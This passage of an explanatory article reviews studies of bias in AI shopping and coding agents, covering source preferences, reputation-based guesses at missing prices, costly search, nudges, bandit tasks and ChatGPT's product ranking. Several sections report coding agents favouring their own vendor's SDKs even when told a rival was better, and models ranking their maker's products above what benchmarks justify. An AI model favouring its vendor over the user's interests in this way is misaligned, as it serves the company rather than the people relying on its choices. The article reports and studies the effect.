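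The researchers, at Seoul National University, used 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. The agent wrote a query, and a search service returned up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The agent could then search again or end the task by selecting as many results as it liked. It couldn't open the pages. An item's source was the site in its web address, such as walmart.com.

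### Matching the items

A site may win more often because it has better items, so Song and colleagues compared items that met the same requirements. One shopper, for example, wanted a machine-washable, baby-blue Star Wars shirt for under $50. A separate language model used each result's title and extract, with the site's name removed, to judge which requirements the item met. On a sample of results, it agreed with human annotators 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

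Two items from the same list formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements. As in the experiments on tool choice, the researchers rotated each list to remove the effect of position. They could then check whether the agent selected each item in a pair when it appeared in the same position, such as third.

They combined these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can rank chess players from the results of their games. Each source s has a rating, β_s. A comparison between items from sources s and t has three possible outcomes, with probabilities in these proportions:

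- The agent selects only the item from s: exp(β_s)
- The agent selects only the item from t: exp(β_t)
- The agent selects both or neither: ν · exp((β_s + β_t)/2)

The number ν sets how common ties are. The preference score, τ, is how much more often the agent should select an item from s than a matched item from an average source, whose rating is 0:

τ_s = (exp(β_s) − 1) / (exp(β_s) + 1 + ν · exp(β_s/2))

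If β_s is 0.6 and ν is 2, for example, τ is about 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A source counts as preferred if its rating is clearly above zero, dispreferred if it is clearly below, and neutral otherwise.

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Among the four most common sources in each domain, the median score was +15 points for those a model preferred and −18 for those it avoided. The models mostly agreed. All 12 preferred Walmart, and ten preferred Booking.com. Half avoided Expedia, which also sells hotel rooms. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

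### How often the worse item won

Song and colleagues then paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. The table shows how often the agent selected the worse item, counting only cases where it selected exactly one of the two. Each figure for a domain is the median across models:

| Domain | Worse item from a preferred source, better item from a dispreferred one | Both sources neutral | Worse item from a dispreferred source, better item from a preferred one |
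|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 83% | 20% | 1% |
| Accommodation | 65% | 19% | 4% |
| Academic papers | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| All | 68% | 19% | 2% |

The worse item won about two-thirds of the time when the difference in source worked in its favour and almost never when it worked against it. These rates, shown in the first and last columns, would be similar if the source made no difference. A dispreferred source usually affected the choice more than a preferred one did. With GLM-5.3-Flash in shopping, the worse item won 32% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a neutral one, but 84% of the time when it came from a neutral source and the better item came from a dispreferred one.

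Some of these choices were probably sensible. The common shopping sources that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A YouTube video may mention every feature a shopper wants, but the shopper can't buy from it. The models' treatment of Travelocity, whose scores ranged from −7 to −36, is harder to justify because it sells hotel rooms just as Booking.com does.

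The extracts also left out some information about each item, so an item that met fewer requirements in its extract might have met more in reality. Suppose a traveller has five requirements. One hotel's extract shows that it meets two, and 90% of hotels on that site meet each of the other three. Another hotel's extract shows that it meets three, but only 50% of hotels on its site meet each of the other two. If the requirements are independent, the first hotel has a 0.9³ = 73% chance of meeting all five and the second has a 0.5² = 25% chance, so the agent should choose the first, even though it looks worse. But if the rates were 70% and 60%, the chances would be 34% and 36%, and choosing the first would be a mistake.

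### Hiding and swapping the source

To measure how much the source's name mattered, Song and colleagues gave 11 of the models the same lists again with the web addresses and site names removed. Restoring the addresses and names raised the scores of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

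These changes are small compared with the typical scores of +15 and −18, though those scores cover only the most common sources. Much of the original preference probably came from other differences between the items, such as how clearly the extracts described them, or from remaining clues about their sources.

Swapping the sources gave a more direct test. The agent had to choose one item from a matched pair, and each item appeared under both web addresses and in both positions. Every model chose an item more often when it carried the preferred address:

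| Domain | Smallest increase | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 points | 40.0 points | 64.7 points |
| Accommodation | 2.5 points | 11.5 points | 24.1 points |
| Academic papers | 8.8 points | 13.8 points | 21.4 points |

Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest increase, choosing a product 82% of the time under the preferred address and 18% under the other. Unlike in the original searches, the agent couldn't select both items, so these effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

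*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had already found similar effects in news. The models it tested chose among three articles about the same event, and swapping the outlets' names changed which articles they favoured. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference. Some preferences made sense, however. In another test, models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

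In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models conflicting information from invented sources and found that simply repeating what a less credible source had said could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one.

All the items in Song and colleagues' searches reached the agent in the same text format, so the swapping experiment can't show whether the agent prefers structured interfaces. In practice, Booking.com and a small hotel's own site differ in both reputation and interface. An agent that favours Booking.com may be responding to either, so a test for legibility bias needs to hide the names.

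### Filling in a missing price

The agents' written reasoning suggests that reputation and legibility could interact when an agent uses a shop's reputation to fill a gap in the data. When choosing the Star Wars shirt, one agent had a result from eBay and a result from Walmart, neither with a price. It chose Walmart's "due to typical Walmart pricing". Another agent chose a rug from Home Depot over one from eBay, reasoning that Home Depot was more likely to provide a clear price.

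Song and colleagues tested this with five models and matched pairs of products, one from a preferred shop and one from a dispreferred shop. They added the same price, within the user's budget, to both products. Separately, they tried a corrective prompt saying that the dispreferred shop usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred shop:

| Model | No change | Same price added | Corrective prompt |
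|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 73.9% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. If an unbiased agent would choose each shop half the time, the missing price accounts for about three-quarters of Tulu's preference but only 6% of Qwen's. Qwen may have been making assumptions about other missing details, such as delivery or quality, or it may simply have favoured the shop.

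The corrective prompt lowered the rate by 7.4 to 22.5 points. It isn't a general remedy, because someone has to know which shop the agent dislikes, and its claim about cheap products may be false. Telling the agent more neutrally that the web address was unrelated to the price changed the rate by at most 1.3 points.

This matters for legibility because messy interfaces often leave gaps of this kind. Suppose two hotels hide their prices behind a form that the agent can't complete. If one belongs to a well-known chain, the agent may assume that its price is reasonable, but not make the same assumption about the unknown hotel. The messy interface would then harm the unknown hotel more, and that hotel would gain more from publishing its price as data.

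Results from product recommendations fit this account. In one experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models compared real brands with invented ones, with both products' specifications in the prompt. When the invented brand had the better specifications, the models recommended it about 97% of the time. They relied on the familiar brand mainly when the products looked the same.

Using reputation to estimate a missing price can be reasonable, and Song and colleagues' agents could not open the page to check. Guessing would be much harder to justify if an agent could find the price with one click, especially if a wrong guess meant booking a worse hotel.

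### How training can create a shortcut

Models may also learn to favour a source because its items were often better during training. Song and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers to the same request more likely. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products. The correct answer was always the product that met one more requirement than the other, whatever its source.

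The researchers gave the products invented source names, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of pairs in one version of the training, 20% in another and 50% in a third. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements.

Before training, the models chose each source about half the time. When one source had supplied the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models chose that source in 70% to 75% of tests, averaged over three pairs of invented names. When it had supplied the better product in only 20% of training pairs, they chose it in 25% to 29% of tests. With balanced training, the rate stayed close to 50%.

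The same method can weaken an existing preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs, and in 50% to 52% after balanced training. When Amazon supplied the better product in only 20% of training pairs, the rate fell to between 18% and 25%, so the correction can easily go too far.

Such shortcuts are often accurate, which makes them easy to learn. In the original searches, the sources that models preferred also tended to have items that met more requirements. Across the 20 most common sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 in accommodation and 0.68 for academic papers. This doesn't prove that the models learned their preferences this way, since the researchers had no record of the original training data.

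An interface could become a shortcut in the same way, though Song and colleagues didn't test this. If an agent in training succeeds more often through APIs than through web pages, it may learn to choose APIs even where a page would give the user a better result. The models in Song and colleagues' study learned a preference that nobody had rewarded for its own sake, whereas Fan and colleagues used a bonus that rewarded tool calls directly. A developer who rewards only good results could therefore still create a legibility bias if most of those results come through structured interfaces.

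### Coding agents and their own vendors

Coding agents often favour services from the company that made them, even when rival services are also easy to call from code. *The Quiet Bundling* reports an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had to add an AI feature to 25 Python programs using a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code for calling a company's services. When free to choose the SDK, Claude Code used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time.

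In another condition, the prompt listed both SDKs with identical descriptions, and Claude Code's preference remained about as strong. The researchers then told each agent, using invented figures, that the rival SDK was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's SDK 88% of the time.

The product around the model had a large effect on this apparent loyalty to a vendor, where the options did not seem to differ in legibility. Without Claude Code, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's SDK 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI's was better. *The Quiet Bundling* attributes the difference largely to a "skill", a bundle of instructions and reference material that comes with Claude Code. In one run, the model cited the skill's description in its reasoning as a reason to use Anthropic's models.

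Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, the documentation for this bundle, says that the bundle provides current reference material and advice for Anthropic's SDK and doesn't activate for code that imports a rival's. Claude Code therefore has help with Anthropic's SDK that it lacks for the rival's. The programs in the experiment imported neither SDK, so the bundle's description alone may have influenced the choice.

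Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, ran a cleaner test. They chose 20 kinds of service, such as file storage and speech recognition, for which several companies offered comparable, documented products. Their agents ran in OpenCode, which isn't tied to any of those companies. They measured bias by subtracting how often three unaffiliated models chose a company's services from how often its own model did:

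| Model | Company | Bias when writing code directly | Bias when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

These were the three largest effects. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a clear bias when writing code directly, and all seven that also worked as agents favoured their own company's services when doing so. Listing the documented alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias.

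Agents also tended to keep using the company they chose first. Each agent wrote a ten-file project in which some later files didn't depend on the service used in the first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in those later files. A developer might welcome this, since using one company can mean fewer accounts and bills. But an agent that made a poor first choice could repeat it throughout the project.

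Even this test doesn't fully separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of legibility. Catal and colleagues note that the services may differ in popularity and documentation, and a company's model may know its own services better from training. They also didn't measure whether the chosen services were worse for the developer. Song and colleagues give stronger evidence that a source's name can matter by itself, because they swapped the web addresses and kept the product descriptions the same.

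A model can also favour its vendor's products when it doesn't have to use them. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI companies' products for various tasks. The models placed their own companies' products an average of 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. This effect is small, but ease of access can't explain it, since the models only had to rank the products.

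## Agents that must pay to look at an option

In the live searches that Song and colleagues studied, agents had to guess missing prices because they couldn't open the pages. Agents can usually open pages, but this takes time and tokens, especially when the pages are messy. So before an agent can use a hotel's value in the rule p · v − c, it has to decide whether finding that value is worth the time and tokens. An agent that opens too few pages will tend to settle for options with structured interfaces, even if it has no preference for the interfaces themselves.

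### When looking is worth the price

The economist Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best way to search when every look has a price. In his model there are several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. The searcher knows the odds for each box, pays a fee to open one, and keeps only the best reward found. If we ignore delays, each box has a reservation value, z, that solves

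c = E[max(V − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of opening the box, V is the unknown reward, and E means the average over everything the box might contain. The right side is the average gain from opening the box for someone who already has a reward worth z, counting the gain as zero if the box contains less. At z, this average gain equals the cost, so the box is worth opening if z is higher than the best value in hand.

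Suppose a structured option is known to be worth 70, while a messy option is worth 100 or 40 with equal chance and costs 5 to inspect. An agent that already has an option worth z gains from inspecting only if the messy option is worth 100, so it breaks even when 5 = 0.5 × (100 − z), or z = 90. The structured option is worth less than 90, so the agent should inspect the messy one. It can then take the better of the two, for an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 − 5 = 80. An agent that compared only average values would have no reason to inspect, because both options average 70.

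The table shows what happens with other messy options that cost 5 to inspect:

| Messy option is worth | Average | z | Average result of looking | Look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 40 | 70 | 90 | 80 | Yes |
| 100 or 0 | 50 | 90 | 80 | Yes |
| 75 or 65 | 70 | 65 | 67.5 | No |

The value of looking at a messy option depends on how good the option might be. Making the bad outcome worse doesn't change that value, because the agent wouldn't choose the option in that case anyway. If a hotel's listing gives few details about its rooms, that uncertainty can be a reason to open its site.

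In the original example, looking is worthwhile if it costs less than 15. An agent that refuses to pay 5 either acts as if looking costs at least 15 or underestimates the chance of finding something better.

With several closed boxes, the searcher should open them in descending order of z and stop once the best reward found exceeds every remaining z. This order can put an option that is worth less on its own first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one technology that will save 100 or 55 with equal chance, or another that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first is also cheaper and quicker to develop. On its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for the second, yet the company should start with the second. If the second succeeds, the company can stop, and if it fails, the company can still develop the first. Starting with the second is worth 56.3,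 slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with the first.

The same reasoning applies when the agent is unsure whether a booking will go through. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and yields R, then z = R − c/p. In the earlier example, the hotel with a structured interface is worth 80 and the one with a messy booking form is worth 100. The structured hotel's z is about 78. The messy hotel's z is higher if the agent succeeds with more than 45% of such forms, in which case it should try the form first, provided failures are obvious and harmless.

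Weitzman's rule requires the searcher to open a box before taking it, but an agent can sometimes book a room without checking the details. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that this option can change both the order of inspection and the point at which to stop. Suppose the structured hotel is still worth 70, and the messy one is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60 and costs 10 to inspect. Inspecting the messy hotel first gives an average of 75 after the inspection cost, while booking it unseen gives 80. The rule also treats every box as independent. If many hotels use the same booking software, trying one form teaches the agent about the others, so the first form's z understates the value of trying it.

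### Following the rule without knowing the odds

Even a small model can reason well about such choices if it knows the relevant probabilities. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave Qwen3-8B three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could check a box or guess, and each check reduced the prize by a known fraction. It followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it didn't know how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when the prompt gave the probabilities. Some of this gap was inevitable, because the best strategy depends on those probabilities. But with its thinking mode off, the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games even when the prompt gave the probabilities.

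A booking agent usually has to estimate the odds itself, and the model did this less well. In another task, it could answer a factual question from memory or first search for a relevant document at a penalty, and it adjusted only weakly to the size of the penalty. In a third, it had to load a data file of unknown format, and could either test its assumptions about the format first or just run its code. Ding and colleagues trained it to maximise its reward after penalties, but it learned to test first every time, however large the penalty for testing was compared with that for running the code. Giving it estimated odds during training made it adapt to the penalties, although its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

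### A game with hidden prizes

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested how models choose what to inspect. They gave eight models a game that psychologists had already used to study nudges in people, and compared the results. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that steers the chooser without removing any options.

The game shows the player a table with a column for each basket and a row for each kind of prize. The player knows how many points each prize is worth, but not how many of each prize a basket contains. Revealing a cell deducts points. The player can reveal as many cells as it likes before choosing a basket. Its score is the value of that basket minus the deductions.

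The condition most relevant to legibility had five baskets and three types of prize. A reveal normally cost 3 points, but in half the games the cells in one row cost only 1 point each. If the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points and the cheap row is for the 1-point prize, starting there saves 2 points per reveal but gives almost no information about which basket is best, because one extra 16-point prize outweighs any possible difference between baskets in that row.

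A later version, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, covers 14 models. When the cheap row had the most valuable prize, people started with it 94% of the time. When another prize was worth more, they still did so 57% of the time, but many models did so much more often:

| Player | Started with the cheap row when another prize was worth more |
|---|---|
| People | 57% |
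| GPT-4o | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% |
| o3 Mini | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% |

The rates for o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were not clearly different from people's. But Claude 3 Haiku started with the cheap row only 1% of the time even when that row had the most valuable prize, and it often revealed little before choosing.

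Some of these choices may have been sensible. If the cheap row's prize is worth 13 points and the best prize is worth 16, revealing the cheap row for a third of the price could well be the better choice, but the study still counts it as suboptimal. The lower price also explains only part of the models' behaviour. In the 2025 version, people started with the chosen row 58% of the time at full price and 81% at the lower price, a rise of 23 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 66% to 93%, a rise of 27 percentage points.

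Starting with the cheap row didn't visibly hurt the better models' scores, since they could then reveal other cells. In the 2025 version, the lower price raised average earnings from 163 to 172 points for GPT-4o, from 165 to 175 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 169 to 179 for people.

The game also differs from the hotel case because no basket was easier to inspect than another. The cheap row gave information about all five. The game is more like a booking service that lists every hotel's price but leaves complaints about noise in the reviews. An agent using that service might give price too much weight for a traveller who mainly wants quiet, but we can't tell from the game whether it would favour a hotel because that hotel was easier to inspect.

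In another condition, the game suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed its largest cell for free, with a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" In the 2025 version, people chose the suggested basket 37% of the time, while every model did so more than 60% of the time. People's earnings hardly changed, but GPT-4o's fell from 171 points without a suggestion to less than 160 with one. The models may have preferred the option they could partly see, but the message also recommended that basket, so they may have been following advice.

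### What reasoning changed

Cherep and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step, or showing them examples of people playing, didn't reliably make them less sensitive to nudges. Only some models trained to reason did better. The larger o3 and GPT-5 behaved much more like people, but o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini nearly always started with the unhelpful cheap row.

GPT-5 became steadily less likely to start with an unhelpful cheap row as its reasoning effort rose from minimal to medium, but Gemini 2.5 Pro became more likely to do so between its low and medium settings. When the suggestion came early, GPT-5 chose the suggested basket 64% of the time at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, compared with 35% for people.

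This improvement was expensive. In games where the player could accept a default basket, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. If an agent needs that much reasoning to decide whether to open a web page, the cost of the reasoning becomes a substantial part of c.

The older models differed in how much they looked. GPT-3.5 Turbo often chose without revealing anything, while GPT-4o Mini uncovered whole rows or columns. In the games without a default, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, less than the 150 it would have earned by picking a basket at random and revealing nothing. GPT-5 earned 167, compared with 161 for people. Every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may well play better.

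### Bandit tasks and early commitment

A bandit task is a repeated choice between options with unknown chances of success. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In each round the player picks one machine and sees only what that machine pays. A single try is weak evidence of how good a machine is, because the result depends partly on chance. The player has to balance exploring, which means trying uncertain machines to learn about them, against exploiting the one that has done best so far. Exploring means giving up what the current favourite might have paid.

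An agent that remembers its past tasks faces a similar problem when it chooses between APIs and booking forms. If the first form it tries fails, it may avoid forms and never discover that most of them work.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found this kind of early commitment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. Their agent had to pass each of 50 simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent saw only how often it had used each peer and how many answers had been correct. The prompt even included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 completed 30 runs each. They tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and then use it almost every time. In many runs, they settled on the less accurate peer.

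Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard method called the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each peer a score:

score = success rate + √(ln t / n)

Here t is the round number and n is how many times the player has tried that peer. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that by round 20 peer A has been right once in 2 tries, and peer B 10 times in 18. A's score is 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72 and B's is 0.56 + 0.41 = 0.97, so the method tries A again despite its lower success rate. The bonus shrinks as A gets more tries.

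When the peers are this similar, ending up with the worse one is weak evidence of a mistake, because even after 25 tries each, the better one would be ahead only about three-quarters of the time. It is more worrying that Qwen often gave nearly all the questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer too early.

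A further test with Qwen suggests that much of the problem was calculation. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 40%, and the researchers measured how often the model chose B in most of the last ten rounds:

| Help with exploring | Runs ending mostly with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50% |
| UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

The model could use the scores well once a program had calculated them. A developer could give a booking agent similar help, without needing a more capable model, by recording its attempts at each kind of interface and calculating when to try a neglected one again.

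*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found a similar tendency to stick with one option in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. In each run, a model made 100 trips to planet X or planet Y to look for gold, with 200 runs for each setting. When both planets had gold 25% of the time, people divided their trips about evenly on average. With the least random settings, the models made at least 80% of their trips to a single planet in 90% to 97% of runs. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

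This did no harm, because the planets were equally good. When X had gold 75% of the time and Y only 25%, the models again performed well, collecting up to 74 rewards, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing X. But they almost always visited X first, so their habit happened to favour the better planet. The experiment didn't include a version in which Y was better, which would have tested whether they could overcome that habit. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning.

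Adding randomness didn't make the models explore sensibly. At the most random setting, Gemini's average fell to 50 rewards, partly because it kept leaving the better planet. An agent that occasionally opens a random web page would have the same problem. It needs to look where the information is most likely to change its choice.

Newer reasoning models can still explore poorly. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, choose batches of experiments from seven existing datasets. The models favoured candidates similar to those they had already tested and avoided uncertain ones. Their written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but a stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to more unusual choices. A tool that estimated uncertainty helped only partly.

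Removing earlier results from the prompt restored exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models stay too close to what is already in the prompt. If shopping agents do the same, a long list of products from an API could make them less likely to look elsewhere, even if opening another site would take little effort.

### From games to real interfaces

In these games, the agent can see the cost of a reveal or a running record of successes. On a real website, the agent has to estimate how long a form will take, how likely it is to work and how good the hidden option might be. Cherep cautioned that nudges might affect agents differently in real-world settings (Dolan, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, 2026).

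*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a setting closer to a real market. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, then messaged businesses to learn about prices and amenities, which was much like opening Weitzman's boxes. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them.

Customers generally made worse purchases as the number of search results grew, so adding messy options to an agent's list may not help if the agent examines or compares them badly. Every business in this market communicated through the same message system, so the agents weren't avoiding a particular kind of interface.

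In a shopping example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5 mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it found, for $19.99. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash checked more options and bought a suitable one for $13.45. Viewing the extra pages was worthwhile unless it cost more than the $6.54 saved. This is a single example and doesn't show how often GPT-5 mini stops too soon.

Agents can also look too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models answering questions made an average of 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough, about 70% more than needed. That calculation assumes a model should stop as soon as it has the right answer, which it can't always recognise. But extra searches also made the models worse at recognising questions that had no answer, so telling every agent to explore more would be a poor remedy.

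The bandit results apply best to agents that keep a record across tasks. If an agent starts each booking with no memory, a form that failed last week can't make it stick to APIs, although its training or instructions may have given it the same habit. An agent with memory has a different problem, because real bookings give it less information than a slot machine would. A hotel booked through an API produces a confirmation, which the agent may record as a success even if a better hotel was available through a form. After a hundred such bookings, its record would make the API look excellent but contain no evidence about the hotels available through forms.

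## Products that rank by interface, and how sellers respond

A shopping agent can favour structured interfaces even if its model has no such preference, because the company that runs the agent can write the preference into the product. For example, the company can rank shops higher if they have a built-in checkout, or instruct the agent to try certain tools first. One such rule can affect millions of purchases, so sellers have a strong reason to adapt.

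### Two rankings in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy some products without leaving the chat. It started with Etsy sellers, and more than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that "Instant Checkout items are not preferred in product results". But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered factors including availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout.

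Both statements can be true because ChatGPT ranked products and merchants in separate steps. Suppose a user asks for hiking boots under $150. ChatGPT first chooses which boots to show by how well they fit the request, and Instant Checkout doesn't help a pair get chosen. ChatGPT then ranks the shops that sell each pair, and offering Instant Checkout can move a shop up.

If two shops sell the same boots on the same terms, preferring the one with Instant Checkout doesn't harm the user, because it is just an easier way to buy the same thing. But shops often differ in price, delivery and returns. If one charges $140 with Instant Checkout and another charges $130 on its own website, the first should rank higher only if avoiding the website is worth at least $10 to the user. OpenAI said its aim was "to optimize the user experience", but it didn't say how it weighted the factors, so Instant Checkout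 might have only broken ties or might have outweighed a lower price.

Structured data could still help a product in the first step. Fradin, of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that merchants who supplied the richest and most current information gave their products the best chance of being chosen. So although OpenAI had ruled out a preference for products that were easy to buy, it had not ruled out one for products with detailed, current information. Some preference for these products is reasonable, since ChatGPT can't confirm that boots are waterproof if it has no information about them.

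### From checkout to product feeds

OpenAI gave up on the first version of Instant Checkout within six months. In March 2026, Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* said that only a tiny fraction of Shopify merchants had it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people decide what to buy. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that early signs suggested shoppers still preferred to pay in the usual way.

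The structured data became more important, however. OpenAI had developed an open standard for Instant Checkout with the payments company Stripe, and now extended it to cover product feeds, the catalogues that merchants send directly to ChatGPT. Target, Best Buy and five other large retailers had already joined, and Shopify supplied its merchants' data automatically. According to TechInformed, OpenAI tells merchants in its documentation that filling in the feed's fields improves ranking as well as display.

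The factors for ranking merchants have changed too. In early December 2026, OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* listed availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller. It no longer mentioned Instant Checkout. The list gives only examples, so Instant Checkout could still be a factor, but that would make little sense now that merchants use their own checkouts.

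ChatGPT usually shows the price from the first merchant on its list. It tries to highlight the cheapest offer it knows about, but the price shown may not be the lowest, so a user who doesn't look further could overpay.

OpenAI also removed the help page's assurance that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". The statement was there on 31 October and gone by 5 December, although the page still said that the results were not ads. The change doesn't prove that partnerships now affect the results.

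### Do feeds win because they are feeds?

The best figures on feeds come from Profound, which sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers, so it benefits if merchants believe that feeds matter. Profound found that feeds supplied 4.3% of ChatGPT's shopping retrievals in late November 2025 and about 20% by June 2026. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported a further shift towards feeds in September.

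Profound also examined about a million product offers from a 30-day period, and about 88% of them came from web pages. The figure was 76% even for merchants that had supplied a feed, so ChatGPT was clearly still reading ordinary pages.

The most striking claim is that about 99.9% of the offers from feeds appeared in first place. But the sample included only offers in first place and in the last two places, so it left out any feed offers in between. Profound's published counts also imply a slightly lower figure, about 98%:

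| Place in the ranking | All offers | From web pages | From feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 406,639 | 294,913 (73%) | 111,726 (27%) |
| Last two | 659,868 | 657,282 (99.6%) | 2,586 (0.4%) |

Feed offers were still far more common at the top than at the bottom. Profound suggests that their fuller, more structured data helped them rank higher, but every feed offer also carried ChatGPT's "Best Price" label, compared with 21% of page offers. The label goes to the lowest price ChatGPT has for a product, so a system that put the cheapest offers first could produce a similar pattern without favouring feeds. Profound would have to compare feed and page offers for the same product at the same price to find an effect of the feed itself.

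Feeds also lacked some useful information. Only 4% of feed offers had delivery details, compared with 75% of page offers. No feed offers showed whether the product was available online, while 79% of page offers did. Every feed offer included the brand, which no page offer did, but this wouldn't help a user who needs a product by a certain date.

### When Claude tries connectors first

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, tries connectors before a browser or the screen, for speed and reliability. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) describes this as using "the most precise tool first".

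The published order does not cover the case where a connector exists but includes only some of the options. Anthropic writes only that Claude "typically" prioritises the fastest method, so Claude might notice that options are missing and open the browser anyway. But an agent that followed the order strictly would stop at the connector and miss the rest.

The harm depends on how many options the connector reaches. Suppose the hotels in a town are worth anything from 0 to 100 to the traveller, with every value equally likely, and the connector lists a random selection of them. The best of n hotels is then worth 100 · n/(n + 1) on average:

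| Hotels through the connector | Hotels in town | Best through the connector | Best in town | Loss from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 91 | 98 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 67 | 89 | 22 |

The connector covers a quarter of the hotels in each town, but stopping at its results costs the traveller about three times as much in the smaller town. If checking the remaining hotels in a browser costs 10, the agent should do so only in the smaller town. A short list of connector results is therefore a good reason to look elsewhere, and the agent can see that the list is short without knowing what it has missed.

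A connector can also list every hotel but omit a fact that matters, such as whether the traveller can cancel.

### Shops that can sell but can't answer

*Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default* (Hunt, 2026) describes a test of 122 Shopify stores in which agents could build a checkout but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. An agent buying a birthday present from such a store might be able to prepare the order without knowing whether it would arrive in time. In the rule p · v − c, the agent would have a good chance of completing the purchase, p, but a poor estimate of what the purchase was worth, v.

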